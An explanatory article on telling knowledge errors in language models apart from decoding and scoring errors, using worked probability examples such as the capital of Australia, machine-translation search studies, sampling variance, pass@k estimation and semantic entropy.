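# Knowledge Errors and Decoding Errors in Language Models: How to Tell Why an Answer Is Wrong

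## How does a language model turn a question into an answer, and where can it go wrong?

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. To answer a question, a program around the network uses those probabilities to write one piece at a time. The text of a wrong answer rarely shows why it is wrong. When a model gives "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, it may not have learned the right answer in training. It may also have stored the fact but failed to retrieve it for that wording of the question, or it may have given "Canberra" the highest probability, but the program randomly picked "Sydney" instead. In other cases, the model did write "Canberra", but the marking program failed to find it.

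A *representational failure* is an error inside the network, where the internal states lack the right answer, represent it too weakly, or change when they should not. A *decoding artifact* is an error introduced later, when a rule or constraint turns the finished probabilities into text. A *scoring error* occurs when the evaluation fails to find a correct answer or marks it wrong. "Knowledge error" is a looser term that usually means a representational failure, although the model may well have stored the fact.

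### From the question to the probabilities

Given the prompt "What is the capital of Australia?", a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The answer depends on the whole input, which is usually more than the question. According to the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), chat models also receive a system prompt, a block of standing instructions that comes before the user's text and can run to well over a thousand words.

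The network turns each token into a vector of numbers and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. A token's vector at a given layer is called its *hidden state*. Each layer updates it with information from other tokens and from the model's parameters, the numbers set during training. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) traced how models recall facts, using prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". In the early layers, the hidden state of the last token in the subject, "Beats Music", gathers attributes of that subject. Information about the relation, here ownership, then moves to the last token of the prompt. Finally, components called attention heads move the matching attribute from the subject's hidden state to that of the prompt's last token. For the Australian question, the hidden state at "Australia" would gather facts about the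 country, and the name of the capital would move from there to the end of the prompt. The study covered only prompts that the model completed correctly, so it doesn't show which step breaks when recall fails.

After the last layer comes the *readout*, which compares the final hidden state with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, write it as an inner product:

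z(v) = ⟨h, W(v)⟩

Here h is the final hidden state after normalization, W(v) is the vector for token v, and z(v) is that token's score, or *logit*. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin, four words with logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 receive probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

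The *logit margin* is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of its rival. Because softmax divides every exponentiated logit by the same sum, the margin equals the natural logarithm of the right answer's probability divided by the rival's. It is positive when the right answer is more probable and negative when the rival is.

At this point the network has finished its computation for this token, but no word has been chosen. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, stresses that the output is the whole distribution and that picking a word from it is a separate decision problem. This step is called *decoding*.

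### Choosing the word

The simplest decoding rule, *greedy decoding*, always takes the most probable next token. Sampling instead draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Aboulalaâ compares the draw to throwing a dart at a line that someone has cut into pieces, each as long as its word is probable. *Temperature*, written T, changes the lengths of the pieces before the throw:

p(v; T) = exp(z(v)/T) / Σ exp(z(u)/T)

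The sum runs over every token u in the vocabulary. Equivalently, the rule raises each original probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature of 1 leaves the distribution unchanged, a lower one concentrates it on the most probable tokens, and a higher one spreads it out. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia and gives Canberra a probability of 0.55, Sydney 0.40 and Melbourne 0.05, where each name is a single token. (The numbers are invented and understate the accuracy of current models. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) includes a correct answer to this question from a model with only half a billion parameters.) Greedy decoding always picks Canberra, the correct answer. Sampling at temperature 1 is wrong 45% of the time. At temperature 0.5, the exponent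 1/T is 2, so the probabilities become 0.3025, 0.16 and 0.0025 before rescaling. These sum to 0.465, so Canberra's probability is 0.3025/0.465, or about 65%, and the model is wrong about 35% of the time.

If Sydney instead has a probability of 0.55 and Canberra 0.40, greedy decoding is always wrong, while sampling at temperature 1 is right 40% of the time.

| Decoding rule | Correct when Canberra has 0.55 and Sydney 0.40 | Correct when Canberra has 0.40 and Sydney 0.55 |
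|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |
| Sampling, T = 0.5 | 65% | 34% |
| Sampling, T = 1 | 55% | 40% |
| Sampling, T = 2 | 46% | 40% |

The logit margin explains the pattern. In the original case, Canberra leads by ln(0.55/0.40), or about 0.32. Temperature divides every margin by T, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the lead to about 0.64, but no temperature can put the other answer ahead. Lowering the temperature therefore makes the leading answer more likely, whether it is right or wrong. In the swapped case, greedy decoding returns the wrong answer because the model's probabilities favour it, so decoding did not introduce the error. Comparing accuracies alone could suggest otherwise, because sampling beats greedy decoding there by 40 points.

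Most answers have more than one token. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compute the probability of a whole answer as the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the question and the tokens before it. Greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step, can therefore miss the most probable whole answer. If one opening token has a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation has a probability of 0.5, the whole answer has a probability of 0.30. If another opening token has a probability of 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9, that answer has a probability of 0.36, but greedy decoding misses it because it picks the first opening token.

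Each chosen token also joins the context for the next step, so a decoding choice alters the hidden states that follow. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) showed how much one token can matter by forcing small reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, to begin that working with "Okay", "To" or a similar word. Starting with "Okay" tended to produce long working with many second thoughts, while starting with "To" tended to produce short, direct working. On questions about capital cities, the direct working did better than the models' usual, longer working. On arithmetic in unusual number bases, openings such as "Okay" improved performance by up to 60%.

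*Exploring the System 1 Thinking Capability of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) contains a vivid case of working that goes astray.

In that paper's transcript, a model with seven billion parameters tries to work out which city contains the Sydney Opera House. It writes early on that the building probably isn't in Sydney, later calls Sydney the capital, and settles on Petersham. The transcript cannot show whether the first false step came from an unlucky draw or from the hidden states behind it, but every later state took that step as input. The distinction between representational failures and decoding artifacts is clear for a single token but becomes less clear over a long answer.

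### From the text to the grade

An evaluation still has to find the answer in the text and judge it. If the model writes "Many people say Sydney, but the capital is Canberra," a program that takes the first city name will extract "Sydney" and record an error. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026), which studies models as labellers of business texts, lists output extraction as a separate source of unstable results, alongside others such as prompt wording and model choice.

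Grading can also introduce errors. Gekhman and colleagues warn that string matching, which compares the characters of an answer with those of a reference, can misjudge paraphrases and answers that are more or less specific than the reference, so they use a second language model as the judge. Graders can disagree because they apply different standards. In another output from *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, a model correctly names Canberra as the capital, then wrongly adds that it is Australia's largest city and lies on the northern coast. A grader that only searches for the word "Canberra" would accept this answer, while one that checks every statement would reject it.

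Grading evaluates only the finished text. Researchers with access to a model's hidden states can look for the right answer at an earlier stage by training a *probe*, a small classifier that predicts something from those states. Gekhman and colleagues trained a probe that takes the hidden state the model produces for a question together with a candidate answer and estimates the probability that the candidate is correct.

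The *AUC* is a common measure of how well such scores work. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct item scores above a randomly chosen incorrect one. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two incorrect ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Scores assigned at random give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

### Five places where an answer can fail

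Along this path, the right answer can go missing in five places:

1. **The model never encoded the fact.** The training text may have lacked it, or the model may have been too small to retain it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, count a fact as encoded if the model can reproduce it in a context like the one it came from. Among Google's Gemma3 models, the share of test facts with no sign of encoding or recall fell from 85% at one billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion.
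2. **The model encoded the fact but does not recall it for this question.** A model may correctly say where the band Oasis played its first gig, yet fail to name the band when the question gives the venue. Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encode 95–98% of their test facts, which come from Wikipedia, but fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third of them without written-out reasoning.
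3. **The right answer is readable inside the model, but a rival outscores it at the readout.** Ruscio and Thompson could pick out the correct first token from intermediate layers in a sizeable minority of the failures they examined, although another token had the higher final logit.
4. **The probabilities favour the right answer, but decoding loses it.** A random draw may land on "Sydney", greedy decoding may discard the opening of the most probable whole answer, or a required format may block the token that the answer needs.
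5. **The model produces the right answer, but the evaluation scores it wrong.** The extraction program may pick up the wrong words, or the grader may reject a valid form of the answer.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) divides the path differently and names six points of failure, including distortion by the tokenizer, ambiguous prompts and human misreading of the output. It also recognizes that a random draw can produce a wrong token even when the model has learned the fact.

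One error can have several causes. When the model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.55 answers "Sydney", the error comes partly from the random draw and partly from the model's narrow preference for Canberra. In *KLEAR* (2026), a study of Korean-language evaluation, GPT-5.4 sorted 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models by type of failure and assigned more than one type to 867 of them, about 15%. This count is rough because it relies on the judgments of one model, which saw the question, the answer and the written reasoning but had no access to the hidden states.

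The meaning of "knows" also depends on the test, so saying that a model "knew the answer all along" means little unless we know which test was used. For Calderon and colleagues, a model knows a fact if it answers correctly across several wordings and in both directions. Gekhman and colleagues tie knowledge to ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which a model can do without ever producing the correct one. Ruscio and Thompson avoid the term because reasonable tests give different results about which facts a model has available.

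### Why the cause matters

Fixing a missing fact requires further training, a larger model or an outside source such as a search tool. More samples will at best produce a lucky guess. If the model has encoded the fact, a different wording or some written-out reasoning may bring it out with less work than new training data. A wrong answer that scores slightly higher than the right one at the readout may also lose under another prompt format. A different decoding rule or a looser format can fix decoding artifacts, and a better grader can fix scoring errors, without any change to the model. The wrong remedy can make answers worse. In the swapped Canberra case, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 cuts accuracy from 40% to 34%.

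*KLEAR* also tested whether models correct their answers when given the relevant knowledge. The researchers supplied it to two of the models on 702 questions and asked again. When the classifier had labeled the error as faulty recall, the models corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of their answers. When it had labeled the error as a misjudgment about when a correctly stated rule applies, they corrected 75.9% and 78.9%. Supplying knowledge worked better on recall errors, which it was meant to fix, but it also fixed most of the misjudgments, so a successful fix is weak evidence about what caused the error.

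## Would a different decoding rule have given the right answer?

Machine-translation researchers divide wrong outputs into search errors and model errors. In a *search error*, the model assigns a correct translation a higher probability than its own output, but the decoding procedure fails to find it. In a *model error*, the wrong translation has the higher probability, so even a perfect search would not help. To tell which error occurred, researchers compare the probability the model assigns to a reference translation with the probability it assigns to its own output.

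*Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) applied this test to a network trained on symbolic mathematics. In 91.6% of the failures, the network assigned the reference solution a lower probability than its top answer, so perfect search would not have fixed them. That share may be somewhat too high, because the network might have assigned a higher probability to an equivalent form of the reference solution.

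### Exact search in machine translation

In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) looked for search errors by using a weaker system to score the 50 best translations from a stronger one. On one task, the weaker model scored one of these translations above its own choice in only 2.5% of cases. They concluded that existing search methods were good enough, but their method could reveal a missed translation only if another system had found it.

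Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, removed that limit with an exact search, which always finds the most probable translation. There are far too many translations to list, but each added token multiplies a partial translation's probability by a number below one. Since the probability can only fall, the search can drop any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete one found so far. They compared exact search with greedy decoding and *beam search*, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations at each step, on 2,169 English sentences translated into German. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

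| Decoding method | Missed the most probable translation | Wrote an empty translation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.6% | 0% | 29.3 |
| Beam search, 10 candidates | 57.7% | 0% | 30.3 |
| Exact search | 0% | 51.8% | 2.1 |

Even with 100 candidates, beam search missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne counted each miss as a search error, even when the missed translation was bad, as it often was. For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was empty, and beam search gave usable translations because it missed these empty outputs.

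One reason is length. Suppose a model gives the empty translation a probability of 0.001 and each token of a good 20-token translation a probability of 0.7. The good translation's probability is then 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008, which is less than the empty one's. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to translations as long as the reference, it scored 37.9 BLEU on about half of the test set, where beam search scored 37.0. The model ranked translations of equal length fairly well, and the problem arose when short translations were compared with long ones.

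Ambiguity adds to the problem. Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) point out in *Jam or Cream First?* that two equally valid translations have to share the available probability, so neither can have more than 0.5. A long sentence may have thousands of valid translations, each with a tiny probability, whereas the empty translation's probability isn't split among paraphrases. Stahlberg and Kumar trained models to estimate separately whether each possible next token was valid, so that several could score highly at once. With these models, exact search reached 37.2 BLEU on English-to-German translation, compared with 15.6 for an ordinary softmax model. This worked only when they gave little weight to the part of the training objective that penalizes tokens other than the reference token.

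The most probable text can be bad even when the model has learned its data perfectly. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) imagine a scientific abstract with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good versions, and training data in which one example in a trillion is instead one of ten bad texts. Each bad text is then more probable than any single good one, although sampling from the model would almost never produce a bad text. Using exact search on LLaMA-7B, they found that the most probable response was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. In two versions tuned to follow instructions, the shares were 16% and 7.7%. When the untuned model's most probable response wasn't empty, the prompt was usually a factual request with a single answer. The comparison with a reference is therefore safer for "What is the capital of Australia?" than for a request to write an essay.

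### What changes for chat models

Chat programs usually sample an answer rather than search for the most probable one. If a random draw lands on "Sydney" although the model gives Canberra the higher probability, the sampling has worked correctly, so this is not a search error. It is still a decoding artifact, because greedy decoding would have given the right answer. Better search may improve accuracy only slightly on short factual questions. Gekhman and colleagues found that picking the most probable of 1,000 sampled answers barely beats greedy decoding.

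Paraphrases can also make the test give the wrong result. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.20 each to "Canberra", "It's Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", and 0.35 to "Sydney". Greedy decoding outputs "Sydney", because the three correct answers begin with different tokens. The reference "Canberra" has a lower probability than "Sydney", so this looks like a model error. But the correct answers have a combined probability of 0.60, so sampling at temperature 1 would be right 60% of the time.

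Adding up the probabilities of an answer's different wordings works only when there are few enough wordings to list. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer, and the answer's total probability is a sum over all the reasoning the model could have written first. Researchers can estimate that sum only by sampling from the model repeatedly.

### Changing only the decoding rule

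A more practical experiment holds the model and prompt fixed and changes only the decoding settings. Researchers run the same questions with greedy decoding, at several temperatures, and with different forms of *truncation*, which removes improbable tokens before the draw. The most common form, top-p, keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If Canberra has 0.55, Sydney 0.40 and Melbourne 0.05, a top-p of 0.9 removes Melbourne and raises Canberra's share to 0.58. (Constrained decoding also blocks tokens, but it does so to enforce a format.)

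If greedy decoding is right and sampling is sometimes wrong, the random draw caused those errors. If greedy decoding is wrong and sampling is sometimes right, the cause is less clear. The model may favour a wrong answer that sampling occasionally avoids, or greedy decoding may have picked a token early in a long answer that led to the error. If the answer is wrong under every setting, decoding is an unlikely cause, but the experiment cannot show whether the model lacked the fact or failed to recall it.

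In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) measured how much such settings change scores. They tested nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on three sets of mathematics problems. They also varied the computers that ran the models and the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random draws.

| What changed | Effect on accuracy |
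|---|---|
| Random seed | Standard deviation of 5–15 points |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points |

Small tests explain much of the seed effect. AIME'24, a math competition exam, has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. If a model has a 30% chance of solving each problem, the standard deviation from chance alone is √(0.3 × 0.7/30), or about 8.4 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged over ten seeds when they varied temperature on this test, which would reduce the standard deviation to about 2.6 points. Chance therefore explains a temperature effect of 15 points less well, although that effect was the largest among many comparisons.

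Higher temperatures tended to give these models better peak accuracy but less stable scores, so greedy decoding is not a neutral baseline. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, after compressing it to about two bits per parameter. With greedy decoding, the model scored 60.6% and got stuck in repetitive loops in 28.8% of its outputs. At a temperature of 0.6, it scored 65.0% and looped in 18.0%. The same change did not help a compressed model with eight billion parameters, which was more badly damaged. It stayed at 16–17% and looped or ran out of space almost every time.

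Very high temperatures cause a different kind of failure, because they move probability to the many tokens that make no sense in context. In *Top-H Decoding* (2025), raising the temperature to 2 cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by up to 73.62% under top-p. Accuracy fell much less under a new truncation rule that limits how spread out the remaining distribution can be. The researchers were testing their own method, but the comparison shows that the effect of temperature depends heavily on the truncation rule.

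On some tasks, changing the temperature barely affects the results. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, compared temperature 0 with vendors' recommended settings and found no significant difference for any of eleven models. Models choose between values in this benchmark, so it does not measure correctness.

Outside researchers cannot run this experiment on many of the most widely used reasoning models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) requested a temperature of 0.5 from every model, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-nano accept only 1.0. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), a field experiment with a graduate economics exam, had the same problem. According to the Microsoft documentation it cites, OpenAI's reasoning models do not support temperature or top-p. They also do not return token probabilities, so researchers cannot make the comparison with a reference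 answer either. DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts a temperature setting but ignores it, so a study can report temperature 0 without having used it.

### Why answers vary at temperature 0

Even where temperature 0 works, the same prompt can produce different answers. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can change the result slightly. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on work by Thinking Machines Lab, explains that this order can change with the number of users' requests a server processes together in a batch, because the batch size affects how the graphics processors (GPUs) divide up the arithmetic. The same prompt can therefore get slightly different logits from one request to the next.

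The differences matter when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two greedy runs of the same question. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two texts differed from that token on.

They ran four models with seven or eight billion parameters on twelve combinations of GPU type, GPU number and batch size, always with greedy decoding. In BF16, a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the twelve combinations. On the 500 problems of MATH500, the standard deviation was only 1.04 points, although more than 90% of the outputs diverged at some point. Either most of the diverging outputs must have received the same grade, or the gains and losses cancelled out.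 With 32-bit numbers, only 2.2% of the MATH500 outputs diverged, and the standard deviation fell to 0.12 points on MATH500 and zero on AIME'24. Larger swings may occur elsewhere. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy moved by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this noise is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) show that when two tokens are nearly tied, tiny changes to the input vectors can switch which one ranks first. For the prompt "The capital of France is", the top token normally has a clear lead, so they altered the input vectors until the top two tokens were almost level. They then tried a grid of further changes no larger than 0.00000001.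 The top token differed between about 16% of neighbouring points on the grid.

An answer that flips between runs at temperature 0 therefore indicates a small logit margin somewhere in the text. Strictly speaking, the flip is not a decoding artifact, because rounding changes the logits before any token is chosen. One greedy run cannot show that an answer is unstable. To reduce the variation, researchers can use 32-bit arithmetic, which doubles memory use and running time, or average over many samples. When Yuan and colleagues drew 64 samples per problem at a temperature of 0.7, the standard deviation between set-ups on AIME'24 was below one point for all four models, even in BF16.

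### Varying knowledge and decoding together

Changing only the decoding rule cannot show how much a lack of knowledge contributes to an error. *NovelAPIBench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) varied both the decoding rule and the information given to the model. It tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open model for writing code, on 1,670 programming tasks. Each task required a particular function, or API, that a software library had added or changed since December 2023. In some runs, the model received no information about the function. In others, it received the function's name and parameters, examples of its use, or fuller documentation. The study compared greedy decoding with five samples per task at a temperature of 0.8.

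Without documentation, the model failed to select the right API in 81.9% of the samples. Giving it the API's name and parameters reduced this to 27.9%, and the conditions that included examples reduced it to 11.3–12.7%. The pattern was the same with greedy decoding, where the error rate was 83.1% without documentation and 41.9% with the name alone, and where full documentation cut it from 79.0% to 9.5% on a subset of 348 tasks. Changing the decoding rule moved the error rate without documentation by about one point, while supplying examples moved it by about 70, so the missing information mattered far more than random sampling for these tasks.

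The selection of tasks exaggerates that contrast. Liu and colleagues kept a task only if the model had failed it three times without documentation at a temperature of 0.8, which removed many tasks that the model could sometimes solve by resampling. They also required GPT-5-mini to solve the task with documentation. The 70-point effect therefore does not apply to coding errors in general.

The experiment also cannot distinguish facts the model never encoded from facts it failed to recall. About 30% of the tasks involved APIs that were already available when the model came out, so its training data may have included them. For those tasks, the documentation may have supplied new information or helped the model recall what it had stored. The main results held when the researchers kept only the tasks with newer APIs.

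The type of failure also varied between samples of the same task. Among tasks with at least one failed sample, 38–53% showed more than one type of failure across the five attempts, depending on the documentation supplied. Shuffling the failure labels at random raised that share to 61–80%, so failures on the same task were more likely to share a type than chance would predict, but the type of one failure was often a poor predictor of the type of the next.

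## What do repeated samples of the same question show?

A single wrong answer may be a rare slip or the only answer the model ever gives. To find out which, researchers ask the same question many times with the prompt and decoding settings fixed. They treat each question as having its own success rate, p, the probability that one sampled answer is correct. If c of n samples are correct, they can estimate p as c/n. Changing the temperature or the wording of the prompt can change p.

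### Estimating a success rate

A few samples give only a rough estimate. Two correct answers out of ten suggest an accuracy of 20%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 56%.

Many studies report *pass@k*, or coverage, which is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct. If p is known, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Putting the estimate of 0.2 into this formula gives 0.67 for five samples, but such results are too low on average, because underestimating p lowers pass@k by more than an equal overestimate raises it. The usual estimator avoids this bias by counting groups of samples:

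pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k samples from n, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those groups that contain only wrong answers. With n = 10, c = 2 and k = 5, there are 252 groups, of which 56 contain no correct answer, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 0.78. This is a rough estimate for a single question, since the confidence interval for p corresponds to a pass@5 between 0.12 and 0.98. Averages over hundreds of questions are much more stable.

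If all n samples are wrong, the estimate of p is zero, but the true rate may be higher. The chance of n wrong answers in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of roughly 3/n.

| Samples, all wrong | Upper limit on the success rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |

A long run of wrong answers therefore shows that a right answer is rare, not that it is impossible or that the model lacks the fact. Gekhman and colleagues found right answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples even though a probe ranked them first.

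### Variation between questions and between samples

Suppose two models each score 50% on a test. One has a 50% chance of solving each question, while the other always solves the same half and never solves the rest. Asking again would fix about half of the first model's errors and none of the second's.

In *Beyond the Singular*, Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) separate these two kinds of variation. For a test of N questions with m samples each, the variance of the score is:

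(μ − μ² − σ²)/(N·m) + σ²/N

Here μ is the average success rate and σ² is the variance of the success rate across questions. The first term comes from the random draws and shrinks with more samples. The second comes from the choice of questions, so only a longer test reduces it. On a 100-question test, the model with a 50% chance on every question has a σ² of zero. Its score has a standard deviation of 5 points with one sample per question and 0.7 points with 50. The all-or-nothing model has a σ² of 0.25, and its standard deviation stays at 5 points however many samples researchers take. With one sample per question, the σ² terms cancel, so researchers cannot distinguish the two models from a single run.

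Real models fall between these extremes. Zhang and colleagues drew 50 samples per question from four open models. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, most success rates were close to 0 or 1. On harder tests they were spread across the whole range, so the models answered many of those questions correctly in some samples and incorrectly in others. For Llama 3.1 8B on MuSR, a reasoning test with 756 questions, the standard error of the score fell from 1.65 points for one greedy run to 1.00 for 50 samples per question. Almost all of the remaining error comes from differences between questions, so drawing more samples per question would barely reduce it.

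The distinction also matters when researchers try to predict which attempts will fail. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) examined 192,000 answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. A measure of each problem's difficulty, which ignored the text of the attempt, predicted success with an AUC of 0.873, as good as many published probes. Bulut also rebuilt a probe that reads a model's hidden states after the first four tokens. Its AUC was 0.849 across all problems but 0.496, no better than chance, among attempts at the same problem, which shows that it mostly detected which problems were hard.

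### What the mix of answers shows

Success rates don't show whether a model's wrong answers agree with each other. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, drew 30 answers at a temperature of 1 for each question in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and sorted the questions by the mix of answers:

- **Mostly correct:** at least half of the answers are right, with occasional errors.
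- **Consistently wrong:** the same wrong answer appears at least half the time. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, one model said Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon, the right answer, once.
- **Two competing answers:** a right and a wrong answer each appear at least five times, with counts no more than five apart. Asked which letter appears in no US state's name, the model gave Q, which is correct, 15 times and X 15 times.
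- **Many answers:** more than ten different answers appear. Asked who wrote *The Kill List*, the model gave more than 20 names, including Frederick Forsyth, the right one, once.

Other categories include questions that the model always answered correctly and questions it mostly refused to answer. The categories can overlap, and together they cover 96% of the errors made by Mistral-7b-instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters.

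Orgad and colleagues then compared greedy decoding with three ways of picking one of the 30 samples. They took one at random, the most frequent answer, or the answer a probe scored as most likely to be correct. The table shows the accuracy of Mistral-7b-instruct on TriviaQA.

| Mix of answers | Greedy | Random sample | Majority vote | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly correct | 88% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
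| Two competing answers | 32% | 45% | 50% | 78% |
| Many answers, right one at least once | 23% | 19% | 38% | 56% |
| Consistently wrong, right one at least once | 11% | 15% | 0% | 53% |
| All questions | 63% | 64% | 67% | 71% |

Some of these figures follow from the definitions, because majority voting must fail when one wrong answer makes up half of the samples, and no selection method can succeed when all 30 samples are wrong. The probe made the largest difference when the right answer appeared in the samples but was not dominant. Over all questions it beat majority voting by only four points, because most questions had either a clear majority answer or no right answer among the samples. On the base version of the same model, which was not trained to follow instructions, the probe did slightly worse than majority voting, scoring 62% against 65%.

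Comparing the greedy answer with the samples gives more information than either alone. Greedy decoding can miss an answer that most samples give, as in the earlier example with three wordings of "Canberra". This happened on 12% of the mostly correct questions. If greedy decoding is right but most samples are wrong, the right answer may have the most probable wording while wrong answers have more probability in total. Greedy decoding was right on 11% of the questions in the table's consistently wrong row.

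Studies that compare only average scores miss such cases. Zhang and colleagues found that the average scores of greedy decoding and sampling differed by at most 4.2 points for any model and test, but gains on some questions can cancel losses on others. In *Hard or Just Unreached?*, Zhou, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested greedy decoding on mathematics problems that a model had missed in all six of its samples. Greedy decoding solved between 0% and 5.9% of them, depending on the model and test. Since six misses are compatible with a sampling success rate of up to 39%, these few successes don't show that greedy decoding can find answers that sampling cannot.

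### Measuring disagreement in meaning

*Semantic entropy* condenses the mix of answers into one number. Another model first groups samples that mean the same thing, usually by checking whether each answer implies the other. If P(g) is the share of samples in group g, the semantic entropy is:

H = −Σ P(g) ln P(g)

The sum runs over all groups. H is zero when every sample means the same thing and grows as the samples disagree more. Without grouping, different wordings of the same answer would count as disagreement. In the Canberra example, the three correct wordings each have a probability of 0.20 and "Sydney" has 0.35. If "Melbourne" has the remaining 0.05, the entropy is 1.48 when each wording counts separately and 0.82 after grouping.

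The formula gives about 3.0 for the author of *The Kill List*, 0.69 for the missing letter and 0.15 for the Welsh town when applied to the counts that Orgad and colleagues report. The last score is low because the model repeated a wrong answer. It would also have been 0.15 if the model had said Blaenavon 29 times and Caerleon once. Semantic entropy can therefore detect answers that change from sample to sample, but it misses errors that the model repeats.

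A model may also keep giving the same "wrong" answer because the answer key is wrong. Zhang and colleagues looked for GSM8K problems on which Llama 3.1 70B gave consistent answers that almost never matched the key. They found 18, and a manual check showed that 44% of them were mislabelled or ambiguous. Consistent errors are therefore worth checking by hand before attributing them to gaps in the model's knowledge.

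### Lucky hits and unlucky misses

With enough samples, guessing alone will produce right answers. On a test with ten options per question, six random guesses would include the right answer 47% of the time. Answers on the AIME mathematics exam are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right answer 63% of the time.

Random guessing is also too weak a baseline, because some answers are more common than others. A stronger baseline lists the most frequent right answers to similar questions, without using the question itself. For questions about where someone was born, it would list the most common nationalities. Its coverage at k is the share of questions whose right answer is among the first k listed. Researchers should report this figure beside the model's pass@k, because only a pass@k above it suggests that the model used the question. Even then, a right answer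 may come from invalid reasoning, which checking the final answer won't reveal.

Repeated misses can also be misleading, because a model may be able to solve a problem that it missed in every sample. Zhou and colleagues tested four open models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on 1,000 problems each from GSM8K and MATH, a harder set. For the problems that a model missed in all six samples, they ran the model six more times with greedy decoding, which involves no random sampling. One run was otherwise unchanged. In each of the other five, they replaced the hidden state of the prompt's last token at layer 26, for instance with zeros, random numbers or a shuffled version of itself. At least one of the six runs solved 10.3–22.9% of the missed problems, depending on the model and test.

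They argue that sampling has a blind spot and that the model can solve many problems for which no sample was correct. The second claim is sound, but the evidence for a special blind spot is weaker because they did not compare the edited runs with six fresh samples. A problem that the model solves 10% of the time has a 53% chance of going unsolved in six samples, and six more samples would then solve it 47% of the time. In their own data, two further samples solved nine of the 51 GSM8K problems that Llama-3.1-8B had missed, while all six unsampled runs together solved ten. For the other three models, two more samples solved 5–15% of the missed GSM8K problems.

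Faulty problems may explain some of the rescues. One of the paper's three examples asks for the difference between two hourly wages. The wage figures are all about $12 or less, yet the official answer is $20. Two edited runs gave that answer and were counted as solving the problem. The edits also change the model's computation, so Zhou and colleagues do not claim that the unedited model could reach these answers in normal use.

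### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

The same uncertainty affects a dispute about how reasoning models learn. In reinforcement learning for reasoning, a model samples several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Yue and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after such training and, according to *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), found that the original models catch up in pass@k when k is large. This suggests that training mainly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find.

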